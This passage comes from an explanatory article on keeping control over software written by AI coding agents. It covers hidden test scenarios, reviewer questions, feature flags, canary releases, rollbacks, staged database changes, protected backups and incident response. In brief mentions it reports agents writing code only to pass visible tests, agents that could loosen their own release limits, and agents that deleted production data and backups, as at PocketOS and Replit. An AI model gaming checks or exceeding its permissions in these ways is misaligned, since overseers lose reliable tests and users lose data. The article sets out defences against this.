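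### What unread code depends on

Both teams began with new code, which let them build the checks and the product together. Lopopolo's team made slow progress at first because the agents lacked tools and structure. The team moved its decisions out of chats and documents and into the repository, where agents could find them. Agents still copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later turned their preferences into rules that agents check and enforce regularly.

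Lopopolo cautions that the results depend heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect them without a similar investment. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, and the team doesn't know how well its design will hold up over several years. Neither Lopopolo nor McCarthy reports how many faults reached users, so their accounts show that teams can ship software this way but not how safe the practice is.

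The approach may also be too expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve. Willison, who visited StrongDM's team in October 2025, calculates that this would add $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

In July 2025, HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for coding agents, began an experiment in leaving code unread, which it later gave up. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the experiment lasted about four months and ended in painstaking manual debugging. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, co-founder Dex Horthy had to investigate a problem that the agents couldn't solve, in a codebase he had stopped following. Horthy argues that a test can show that a bug is gone but miss a design choice that causes trouble months later. Newer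 agents might have solved the problem themselves, but the team would still have to debug unfamiliar code whenever an agent got stuck.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses who is responsible when such software fails. If an access system lets in the wrong person because of an error no human saw, the fault might lie with the engineers who designed the factory, the provider of the model or the company that sold the product. StrongDM could truthfully tell a customer that its software passed a satisfaction threshold, but no industry standard defines an adequate score. Software contracts still use the same disclaimers as when people read the code. The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its scenarios and scores, but says none has.

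Another objection in the article is that a model judging code written by a similar model may share its blind spots. Keeping the scenarios hidden stops an agent from writing code just to pass them, but it doesn't make the judge more independent. People can supply some of that independence by deciding what the scenarios should contain. StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole, so people still exercise judgement without reading the code.

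Osmani proposes letting agents run without human review only where a check takes few resources, runs often and is hard to fake. One example is a nightly job that fixes a single kind of linter violation and opens one small pull request. Osmani would keep people involved in changes to login systems, billing and interfaces that outsiders rely on. By that standard, StrongDM chose one of the least suitable products for its experiment. Meta's RADAR is closer to Osmani's proposal, since it merges changes without a human reading them only if it rates them low-risk.

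A hidden scenario could catch the error in the late-fee change. In it, a customer has thirty days to pay under their contract, pays on day twenty, and should owe no late fee. Agents could run the scenario against every new version of the shop's software, but someone who knows about the contract would have to write it first.

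## Checks that need a person who knows the users and the dependent systems

A *context-dependent check* requires knowledge of users, other teams or business commitments that the code does not record, such as a contract that allows thirty days to pay. The person with that knowledge is often not a programmer and may never see the diff.

### A deletion job that passes every check

In this invented example, an online service with 200,000 accounts stores tax documents and receipts. In late November, a manager asks for a job that deletes accounts unused for 180 days, because she wants to stop keeping personal data that nobody needs. A developer passes the request to an agent.

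The agent writes a nightly job. Its tests all pass, confirming that the job deletes an account last used 181 days ago and keeps one last used 179 days ago. A trial run on a copy of the database finds 12,000 accounts to delete, or 6% of the total, which seems plausible to the developer.

The support lead would have objected immediately. About 3,000 of those accounts belong to people who log in once a year, in April, to file their taxes. Every spring, many of them write to support because they have forgotten their passwords. By late November they have not logged in for more than seven months, and they would discover the deletion when they next needed their documents.

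No check fails, because the agent did what the manager asked and the mistake is in the request. The type checker confirms that the limit is a number, and the tests confirm that it is 180 days. The security scanner finds no known weakness. A second model finds that the diff matches the request. A capable model might warn that some customers could be seasonal, but the diff doesn't show whether this service has 3,000 of them or none. A rule against deleting more than 1% of accounts at once would have stopped the job, if the company had one, but someone would still have had to decide whether the 12,000 deletions were right.

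The result of a trial also depends on the time of year. In June, the tax filers would have been away for only two months, so the job would have left them out. The developer would have seen a count closer to 9,000 and no sign that the job would cause trouble in the autumn.

The upload dates in the database were a clue, since these customers upload all their files in April. A reviewer who checked the dates for 20 of the 12,000 accounts, chosen at random, would have had a 99.7% chance of including at least one tax filer. But neither the developer nor the agent had a reason to check them.

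Once the support lead has explained the problem, the team can record it as a test:

```python
def test_keeps_customer_who_returns_each_april():
    account = make_account(last_login="2026-04-11")
    assert account not in accounts_to_delete(today="2026-11-25")
```

The account here has been unused for 228 days, so the agent's job fails the test. The team must also change the old test that expects deletion after 181 days, because no single limit can satisfy both. An agent could then pass the new test by raising the limit to 400 days. But US taxpayers can extend the filing deadline from April to October, so someone who files in April one year and October the next would be away for about 550 days and would still lose the account.

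### What to ask before approving a change

The support lead knew how customers behave. For another change, someone in sales or accounts, or an engineer who repaired the same system two years ago, might have the missing knowledge. A reviewer can look for it by asking these questions.

| What someone may know | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How users really behave | Who uses this in a way that the request doesn't mention? | Activity over at least a full year, a random sample of affected accounts, a support colleague's answer |
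| Dependants that nobody recorded | Who would notice if this output changed or disappeared? | Logs of which people and programs read it, replies from the teams that receive it |
| Promises to customers | Has anyone told a customer that this would stay the same? | Contracts, published terms, sales emails, the account manager |
| Timing | What else is happening when this takes effect? | The finance, sales and support calendars, trial runs with dates from other seasons |
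| Past failures | What went wrong the last time someone changed this? | Incident reports, reverted changes, the engineer who fixed it |
| Whether the request is right | What problem should this solve, and would a smaller change solve it? | The person who asked, a measurement of the problem |

The last question can save the most work, because code that correctly carries out a mistaken request is still harmful. In the deletion example, the manager wanted to remove data that nobody needs, but the tax filers need theirs, so deleting it would not serve that purpose. In the late fee example, the shop may want customers to pay sooner, and a reminder on day ten might achieve that without breaking anyone's contract.

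If the company keeps access logs for only 30 days, they won't show a report that the finance team runs every January. Silence from other teams is weak evidence that nobody depends on the output, since the right person may not have read the message. Recording who answered and what they checked helps a later reviewer decide how much weight to give the answer.

The six questions are most useful for consequential changes and unnecessary for correcting a spelling mistake. No study has tested whether asking them prevents harm. Asking them before the agent starts avoids a rewrite, as when a pair programmer raises a question before their partner writes the code.

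### Why reviewers struggle to understand a change

Long before agents wrote code, reviewers had trouble finding out why a change was needed. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft who reviewed colleagues' code. They also classified 570 review comments and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. They found that the main difficulty was understanding the change. One senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change".

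Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. The survey covered knowledge of the code, so it doesn't show that knowing the users helps in the same way. But a reviewer who has never met the users is even less likely to learn about them from a diff than about the surrounding code.

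Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and twice as many suggested tidier code. Most of the 78 defect comments pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and only six raised a high-level problem. These counts don't show how many defects the reviewers missed, and one remark about 3,000 tax filers could matter more than a hundred about variable names. But they do suggest that a team shouldn't expect an ordinary review to produce such a remark by itself.

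When the written description wasn't enough, reviewers often talked to the author. If an agent wrote the code, the reviewer can ask it how the deletion job works. To find out why the company wants the deletions, the reviewer has to ask the developer or the manager, unless someone has told the agent.

### Shortcuts in reviewing an agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in 2025. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. The researchers think this was partly because the tasks were small. On large production systems, an agent typically finished in "a few dozen seconds to a minute", as one developer put it.

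Reviewing the result was harder. Developers found code they hadn't written difficult to follow, and each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to recheck everything in case it had changed other parts. They used four shortcuts to cope. The last column applies each one to the invented deletion job.

| Shortcut | What developers did | What it would reveal about the deletion job |
|---|---|---|
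| Trusting the plan | Treated the agreed plan as a reliable account of the agent's work | The plan specifies 180 days, and so does the code |
| Trusting the tests | Took passing tests as proof that the code was correct | Every test passes |
| Skimming | Looked over function names, summaries and explanations | Nothing looks out of place |
| Deferring to the agent | Accepted its work in areas they didn't know | A developer new to the service has no reason to object |

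One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, but both agents can give the same wrong answer if the prompt is mistaken.

The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. They didn't measure how often the shortcuts let a mistake through. One developer thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. In the deletion example, the specification captured what the manager had asked for but left out the tax filers, because the manager didn't know about them.

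### Control without reading the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a more extreme case than these developers'. Agents built a platform to support note-taking, scheduling and payroll at a healthcare practice. The platform's operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not realistically review the code. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

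She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's approach before it wrote any code. After a separate agent had reviewed the code, she tried the feature herself in a private test copy. She had to approve every change before it reached production, and the agents had no access to production data. She also decided which lessons the agents could store for later sessions. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies for independent recommendations.

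This arrangement worked best for features she could see, because she could try a page and judge whether it behaved as she intended. She couldn't see whether a backup was usable, so she depended on automated monitors, and several of these were misleading. Some backup monitors confirmed only that steps in the process had happened, not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running but reported no failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if three of 20 checks never ran and the other 17 passed, it would show 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

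Ferris and Bonilla identify four concerns from these incidents, which a team can turn into questions about any automated check:

- Does it observe the intended outcome, or something easier to measure?
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Do missing or empty results remain visible?
- Could a wrong result trigger a harmful action before anyone sees it?

The operator, who told the researchers "I don't trust a test just because it passes," also learned to verify the tests by recreating a failure and confirming that the relevant check caught it.

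The researchers later compared the platform's checks with four outside sources of security guidance that nobody had consulted while building them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. But a check can cover a subject and still give the wrong result, as the backup monitors did. The study doesn't establish that the platform was secure or complied with health privacy law. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

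The case involves only one operator, but it suggests a sensible division of work. Someone who knows the users can decide what the software should do and check whether its visible features work as intended. A technical colleague could check the backups, audits and other parts that the operator can't judge by using the product.

### Whether the context can be written down

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes a strong case for ending mandatory human review of routine changes. It argues that agents can find defects, enforce style and explain code faster and at lower cost than people. People who must review everything an agent writes will approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. Monperrus would still reserve some changes for people, including those "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The deletion job is such a change but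 looks routine, so a team that refers only the exceptions to a person first needs a way to recognise them.

One solution is to give agents the missing requirements. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed another 80. Interviewees said that the reasons for design decisions often existed only in developers' heads. Among survey respondents, 83.8% thought it was effective to write recurring knowledge into reusable instructions, and 83.5% thought it was effective to have agents pause and refer unresolved gaps to people. Builders of agents evidently don't expect written instructions to make questions unnecessary. Some also warned that giving an agent too much material can obscure what matters.

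Companies have begun to collect this knowledge during ordinary work. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system at the software company SAP that gathers lessons from coding tasks, with the contributors' approval, and turns them into questions and answers for later agents. Dhanyamraju and Raghav are still evaluating whether the system improves the agents' work.

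Agents can also discover some unwritten rules through practice. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of existing functions, had an agent rewrite them from a description, and ran both versions on the same inputs. A difference in the results could reveal a rule that the agent had missed. Their system attaches the rule to the relevant code and shows it to any agent that later works there. On new tasks, agents' success rate was 16.7% higher, in relative terms, with this system than with the best alternative.

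In one of the failures that led to this method, an agent wrote a function to set up a document search system. The function ran without an error but failed every test. One reason was that it didn't add its language model to a shared directory used by other parts of the program, so those parts silently used a different model.

The method can find this kind of rule because the original code follows it. No function in the deletion example treats April customers differently, so rewriting functions would not reveal those customers. Jiang and colleagues also found that the agent never searched for the missing rules and gave no sign of noticing a gap. Even if the support lead's knowledge were in a searchable archive, an agent might not search it for seasonal customers.

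People also leave things out when they try to write down everything they know. A support lead asked to list every important fact about customers could fill many pages and still omit the tax filers, because nothing had ever threatened their accounts. A proposal to delete accounts after 180 days would remind the lead of them. This is the best argument for showing people particular changes as well as collecting their knowledge in advance.

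More capable agents may get better at thinking of such cases, but researchers disagree about how soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the leading agents' papers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Both results concern AI research, not changes to production software, and neither shows that the gap is permanent.

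Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks.

The deletion job can be partly verified. Once someone thinks of seasonal customers, a query can count them in seconds. Otherwise, the mistake becomes obvious only in April, so an agent that learns from results would have to wait months to learn from it. The reviewer's questions would be just as useful if an agent asked them. A better agent might routinely check for seasonal use, more reliably than a busy reviewer. It could also search past support messages or ask the support lead.

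Noticing and asking may therefore not always be human work. For now, much of the answer still comes from people who deal with customers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that some decisions depend on information that only a specific individual has, even if agents write nearly all the code. That may change if agents take over the conversations with customers.

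The company has to choose between deleting old personal data sooner and keeping it for people who return once a year. An agent can count the accounts and describe the options, but responsibility for the choice is harder to hand over because the company has to answer to its customers.

### Showing people something other than a diff

The important part of the diff is a single number among lines of code that the support lead may not be able to read, so sending the lead the diff would not be the best way to ask for help. Wang and colleagues propose that agents present evidence suited to the task and to the person checking it. For a web page, they suggest showing how it looks. For a program that processes data, a short document could explain the main steps, such as how it handles missing values.

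For the invented deletion job, different people could receive different evidence.

| Person | Evidence to show | What they might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Support lead | Accounts due for deletion, grouped by month of last login, with upload dates for 20 chosen at random | Thousands of people who were last active in April |
| Finance manager | The same accounts, grouped by subscription and unpaid balance | Customers who have paid for the whole year |
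| Privacy officer | The kinds of data that the job deletes and keeps | Copies of documents that remain in another system |
| Database engineer | The deletion command and its measured running time | A nightly job that slows the service for other users |

Wang and colleagues define verifiability as how closely people's judgements of an agent's output match the correct ones. A team could measure this by planting mistakes in a set of changes, giving half the reviewers a diff and the other half tailored evidence, and comparing how many mistakes each group catches. Their position paper doesn't report such an experiment, and it leaves open how much information people can take in before their judgement suffers.

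Tailored evidence can also leave out something the reviewer needs, because someone has to choose what goes into a chart or summary, whereas a diff includes every changed line. If the agent showed the support lead only how much storage the deletions would save, the lead might approve them. If the agent's analysis missed seasonal customers, its evidence is also unlikely to group accounts by month.

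A team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what information reviewers must see for each type of change. For a mass deletion, that could include activity by month, a random sample of the affected records, and the number of those records that belong to paying customers. As with approval requests, software outside the agent should supply this information, and the support lead can ask for more.

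## Releasing a change gradually and undoing it

Even when the right people approve a change, they can miss a mistake. Releasing the change gradually limits how many users the mistake reaches, and undoing it quickly shortens the time they are affected. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance from Google's reliability engineers, reports that new program versions and new configuration trigger most of the company's incidents.

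### Feature flags

A *feature flag* is a setting that a running program reads to decide whether to use a piece of code. Suppose an agent writes a new calculation of delivery charges for the online shop, and the team puts it behind a flag:

```python
if flag_is_on("new_delivery_charge", customer):
    charge = new_delivery_charge(order)
else:
    charge = old_delivery_charge(order)
```

The team deploys this code with the flag off, so nothing changes for customers. It then turns the flag on, first for staff, then for 1% of customers and finally for everyone. If the charges are wrong, someone turns the flag off, which takes seconds and needs no new deployment. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese edition of the same guidance, adds that when a release contains several features, a team can switch off only the faulty one.

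A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 shows what can happen without a flag. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report. On 29 May, engineers added a check of customers' usage limits and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so the release looked healthy everywhere. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed an off switch within 40, Cyber Security News reports. Most regions recovered within two hours, but one took much longer because its policy database was overloaded, according to Google's statement in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*.

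ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google said a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. That would have required a test with similar blank fields. Without such a test, the flag might have been on everywhere by 12 June, though engineers could then have turned it off straight away.

Flags can also cause outages. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google Cloud (2025) mistakenly disabled a flag, and customers had trouble for 8 hours and 42 minutes. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a global outage in December 2025 that involved a control flag. It now releases most configuration changes gradually, as it does new code. An agent with permission to switch flags should have to release those changes gradually too.

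### How a canary release works

In a canary release, automation installs the new version on a few servers, called the canary, and sends them a small share of requests. The other servers, called the control, keep running the old version. Monitoring software measures the two groups separately for a set time. If the results are similar, the canary gets a larger share. Otherwise, the software halts the release and sends all requests back to the old version.

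The groups need separate measurements because a small canary barely affects the total. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests but receives 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise. Measuring the canary separately makes its 20% error rate obvious.

The groups also have to run at the same time. Comparing the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday would mix the effect of the change with the difference between a working day and a weekend. Google similarly warns against measures that cover too long a period. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the measure is errors per hour, the count will include errors from before the canary started.

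Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*.

### How often a canary misses a fault

Suppose a fault affects 1 request in 10,000 at random, and the canary handles 20,000 requests. The chance that none of the requests is affected is 0.9999^20,000, or about 13.5%. The canary would need about 30,000 requests to bring this chance below 5%, and about 46,000 to bring it below 1%.

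A fault can also cause failures in the canary and still go unnoticed. If the old version already fails 1 request in 1,000, the canary will have about 20 failures even without the fault, and that number will typically vary by four or five from one canary to the next. The fault adds two on average, which is too few to stand out.

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, so frequent releases leave less time for each. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes one company whose volume of changes has grown. If the shop gets 40,000 requests an hour and sends 5% of them to the canary, the canary takes ten hours to receive 20,000 requests. A team that releases 20 times a day can give each canary at most 72 minutes, or 2,400 requests, and the chance of seeing no failure rises to 79%. Sending half the traffic to the canary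 would reduce that chance to 9%, but would expose half the customers to every mistake.

These calculations assume that the fault can occur in the canary's traffic. If the fault is in a month-end job that doesn't run during the canary, the canary will miss it, however many requests it handles. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of the work it tests, but few teams will hold a release until the end of the month. The others can run the job before the release on a copy of the data, with the date set to the 31st.

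It also matters which users receive a change first. When Cloudflare changes one of its systems, it releases the change to free customers first, which protects paying customers. But a fault in a feature that only paying customers have would not appear at that stage.

### Faults that raise no error

If the new version charges £19 for a £29 kettle, every request still succeeds, so the canary's error rate is zero. The late-fee change would also pass, because the shop would send the wrong invoices without any technical failure.

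A change may cause failures in other systems that don't show up in the changed one. For example, Cloudflare runs a service that looks up the numeric addresses of websites. A change accidentally altered the order of records in its answers, and some programs that relied on those answers could no longer use them.

Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to see in a canary. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) followed code at Google for a year. Engineers reverted AI-generated changes about 10% less often than human-written ones. But computing time grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. The study is observational, so the two groups of functions may have done different work. Spread over a year of releases, such growth would hardly show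 in any one canary. Google's canary guidance also recommends error rates and response times over processor use, which varies for many harmless reasons.

A team can add business measures, such as average order value or refunds per hour. These would reveal a mistake that halves every price, but probably not one wrong price among 5,000 products. Complaints can reveal some of the mistakes these measures miss, and software can now read complaints too. *AI in SRE* describes a Google system that groups similar complaints from support messages, forums and social media. The system has been the main source of warning for many outages.

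### Which decisions software can take

Software can halt a release without asking anyone, because a mistaken halt usually causes only a delay. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) lists alerting a human as a possible outcome of a canary, alongside continuing and rolling back. The table shows one way to divide these decisions between software and people.

| Situation | What software can do | What a person has to decide |
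|---|---|---|
| The canary fails far more often than the control | Halt the release and restore the old version | Whether to try again after a repair |
| The canary had too little traffic to judge | Hold the release at its current share | Whether to wait or accept the risk |
| Average order value falls by 8% | Hold the release and alert someone | Whether prices are wrong or a sale has begun |
| The new version has changed stored data | Halt the release | Whether to restore the old version or repair the new one |
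| Customers have received wrong invoices | Stop sending more | Whom to refund and what to tell them |

People also choose the measures and limits beforehand. An agent can propose them, but it shouldn't be able to loosen the limits for its own change.

Automatic rollbacks need conditions on when they can run. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) note in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* that returning to an earlier version is generally safe, but may not be while the service is receiving new configuration.

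### What a rollback leaves behind

If the previous version of the program is still running on standby, a rollback takes one change to the routing.

Agents make rollback harder because they add many other changes between releases. If the team has merged 30 changes since the faulty one, going back to the last good version removes all 30, perhaps including a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". They recommend turning off the faulty feature with a flag, or having AI quickly write and deploy a targeted repair. The flag is safer where there is one, because a repair written during an outage is a new change that may also be wrong.

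Rollback also doesn't reverse what the new version has already done. Suppose the new version deleted 400 customer records, emailed 2,000 people and took 150 payments. The old code is back within minutes, but the records are still missing, the emails are in people's inboxes and the money has left their accounts. A refund is a second payment, which may arrive days later and won't cover an overdraft fee caused by the first. The old code may also fail on data that the new code wrote, such as an order with the status "part shipped", which the old version doesn't recognise.

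A team can design the program so that some of these effects can be undone. For example, the program can hold emails in a queue for an hour, hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, or reserve money on a card and collect it only when the order ships.

### Renaming a database column in stages

Suppose an agent is renaming the column `delivery_status` in the shop's orders table to `shipping_status`. Doing this with one command would immediately break every program that uses the old name. A canary release wouldn't contain the damage, because the old and new versions share a database. It is safer to add the new column and keep the old one until no program uses it.

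| Stage | What happens | Can the agent proceed alone? | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add | Add an empty `shipping_status` column | Yes, once the migration checks pass | Remove the empty column |
| 2. Write to both | Release code that fills both columns but still reads the old one | Yes, with the usual review and canary | Roll back the code |
| 3. Copy | Copy the old values in small batches, then compare the columns | Yes, if it stops at any mismatch | Copy again |
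| 4. Move readers | Change each program to read the new column | Only for programs in its own repository; other teams move theirs | Read the old column again |
| 5. Remove | Stop writing to `delivery_status`, then delete it | **No. Someone must confirm that no reader remains** | Restore from a backup |

The copying must wait until every server runs the code from stage 2, because a server on the old version fills only the old column. The agent can then run this command on one batch of orders at a time:

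```sql
UPDATE orders
SET shipping_status = delivery_status
WHERE shipping_status IS DISTINCT FROM delivery_status
  AND id BETWEEN 1 AND 10000;
```

It changes only the rows where the columns differ, so repeating it is harmless as long as programs still treat the old column as correct.

The agent can search the code and the database's access logs for anything that still reads the old column. It may still miss a spreadsheet that someone in accounts fills from this table at month-end. Before deleting anything, the team can block access to the column for five weeks while still writing data to it. Any missed program or person that tries to read the column in that time will get an error, and an engineer can restore access in a minute. A yearly report might not run during those five weeks, so the person who confirms the removal should know when finance runs its reports as well as how the code works.

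### Backups that an agent can't delete

Recovering from a mistaken deletion depends on having a backup. If the same credential can delete the database and its backups, one mistaken command can remove both. At PocketOS, the backups depended on the volume that the agent deleted. It is safer to keep backups in a separate account. The production system can add backups there but can't change or erase them, and the agent never receives the account's password.

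The only convincing test of a backup is to restore it, which confirms much more than a "backup completed" message does. An engineer or a scheduled job loads the backup into an empty database, cut off from the email and payment services so that the test can't contact customers. The team then counts the records, opens some that it knows, tries the shop on the restored data and notes how long the whole process took.

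Restoring a 2 a.m. backup after a deletion at 5 p.m. loses 15 hours of orders. Many databases can also keep a log of every change and replay it up to the moment before the deletion. That log needs the same protection as the backup. A live standby copy is no substitute for a backup, because it repeats the deletion within seconds.

Restoring the whole database also discards good changes made after the mistake. The Stack argues that the Replit incident showed a need for tools that undo an agent's specific actions. Without such a tool, engineers can restore the backup to a separate database and copy only the missing records into the live one.

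People also need practice. Vercel's *Agent responsibly* credits a rehearsed switch to another database with sparing its customers the effects of a real outage at Microsoft's cloud service. Cloudflare's engineers reached their repair tools through the company's own network, so an outage of that network could lock them out. The company built emergency access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026.

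### Who responds, and what they need to know

Vercel, which hosts websites, tells developers not to submit agent-written code unless they would be comfortable "owning a production incident" linked to it. That is a good test for the author, but the author may be unavailable when an incident happens. The first person to respond is usually the engineer on call, who may never have seen the request or the diff. For a consequential change, a team should therefore name in advance both an on-call engineer who can undo it and the person who requested it, who knows what it was supposed to do.

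Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe how Google's engineers stop the harm to users before they look for the cause. To do that, an engineer needs to know what changed and when, how to turn it off, whether the old version can read the new data, and what the change has already deleted, sent or charged. The engineer can stop the harm without understanding every line, but whoever repairs the code has to understand it.

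Google also uses agents to respond to incidents. One investigates alerts and fixes minor incidents by itself, but needs a person's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, it hands its findings to an engineer. A separate program checks each proposed action and does a dry run first, and engineers can pause all agent activity with a "red button". In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written theory of the cause reduced the average time to stop the harm by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a reduction of about 44% from AI-generated dashboards, but only for incidents that the dashboards support, which may be easier to resolve.

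When an agent made the change, the responder also needs a record of its actions:

- the request it received and any plan that someone approved;
- each command, with its time, target and result;
- the account it used and who or what approved each action;
- the records it altered, with their earlier values where possible.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend that agents have identities separate from people's and that nobody be able to edit the record of what agents do. If an agent acts under a developer's name, an incident responder can't tell which of them ran a command. Google also logs the agent's stated reasoning, which can suggest where to look, but the commands are better evidence of what happened.

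### Evidence on recovery and understanding

There is little good evidence on whether production takes longer to recover when agents write the code. In Harness's *The AI Multiplier Effect*, a February 2026 survey of 700 engineers and managers, teams that used AI for coding several times a day reported an average recovery time of 7.6 hours, compared with 6 hours for daily users and 6.3 for weekly users, so recovery time didn't rise steadily with AI use. These are respondents' own estimates, and Harness, which sells release software, acknowledges that the survey doesn't establish a cause. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on 22 million automated workflows and reports that developers are repairing broken shared code sooner than they did earlier in the year. That code had failed its automated checks, so the figures don't measure recovery in production.

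Studies of reverts show how often people undo changes, but not how quickly. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed changes in public repositories for 90 days and reports revert rates of 6.1% for the agent Codex, 14.5% for the agent Devin and 11.5% for people. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later changes to the same file, so some of the reverts counted may have undone a different change. People also chose which tasks to give each agent, so the differences in rates may partly reflect the tasks. The data ends in July 2025.

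The evidence on understanding is more direct. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, researchers and developers write one short piece of code themselves and another with an AI chatbot, then planted errors in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error found |
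|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

An engineer called at night to repair an agent's change is closest to the last row, unfamiliar code. In that row, 12.7% of the errors people marked weren't errors, compared with about 3% in the other two, and a false lead during an outage wastes time. The gap between AI-assisted and unfamiliar code was larger than the gap between self-written and AI-assisted code, so it probably helps to call someone who worked on the change, even if an agent wrote the code. That advantage may fade as people forget the code. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code, and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code, by remembering the original. They did this in the same session, whereas a fault that appears at month-end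 may come weeks after the change. The tasks were also tiny compared with a production system.

Developers can produce working code without understanding it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), test results matched understanding for eight of ten experienced developers who used an AI assistant. Of the other two, one passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed only 31 but explained it well. An engineer at A Place for Mom, quoted by AAIF, calls this lack of understanding "comprehension debt". The engineer's team merged 2,822 agent-assisted pull requests in ten months. A developer can now finish two days' work in two hours, but may not understand it well enough to debug it at 2 a.m.

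The responder can ask an agent to explain the code, but *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents can struggle to understand code too. Simpler code may help. Balepur and colleagues found that the students they tested understood their programs better when the agent had written simpler code. A team can also check whether the engineer on call understands a consequential change before it goes live, by asking them to explain it and switch it off in a test copy.
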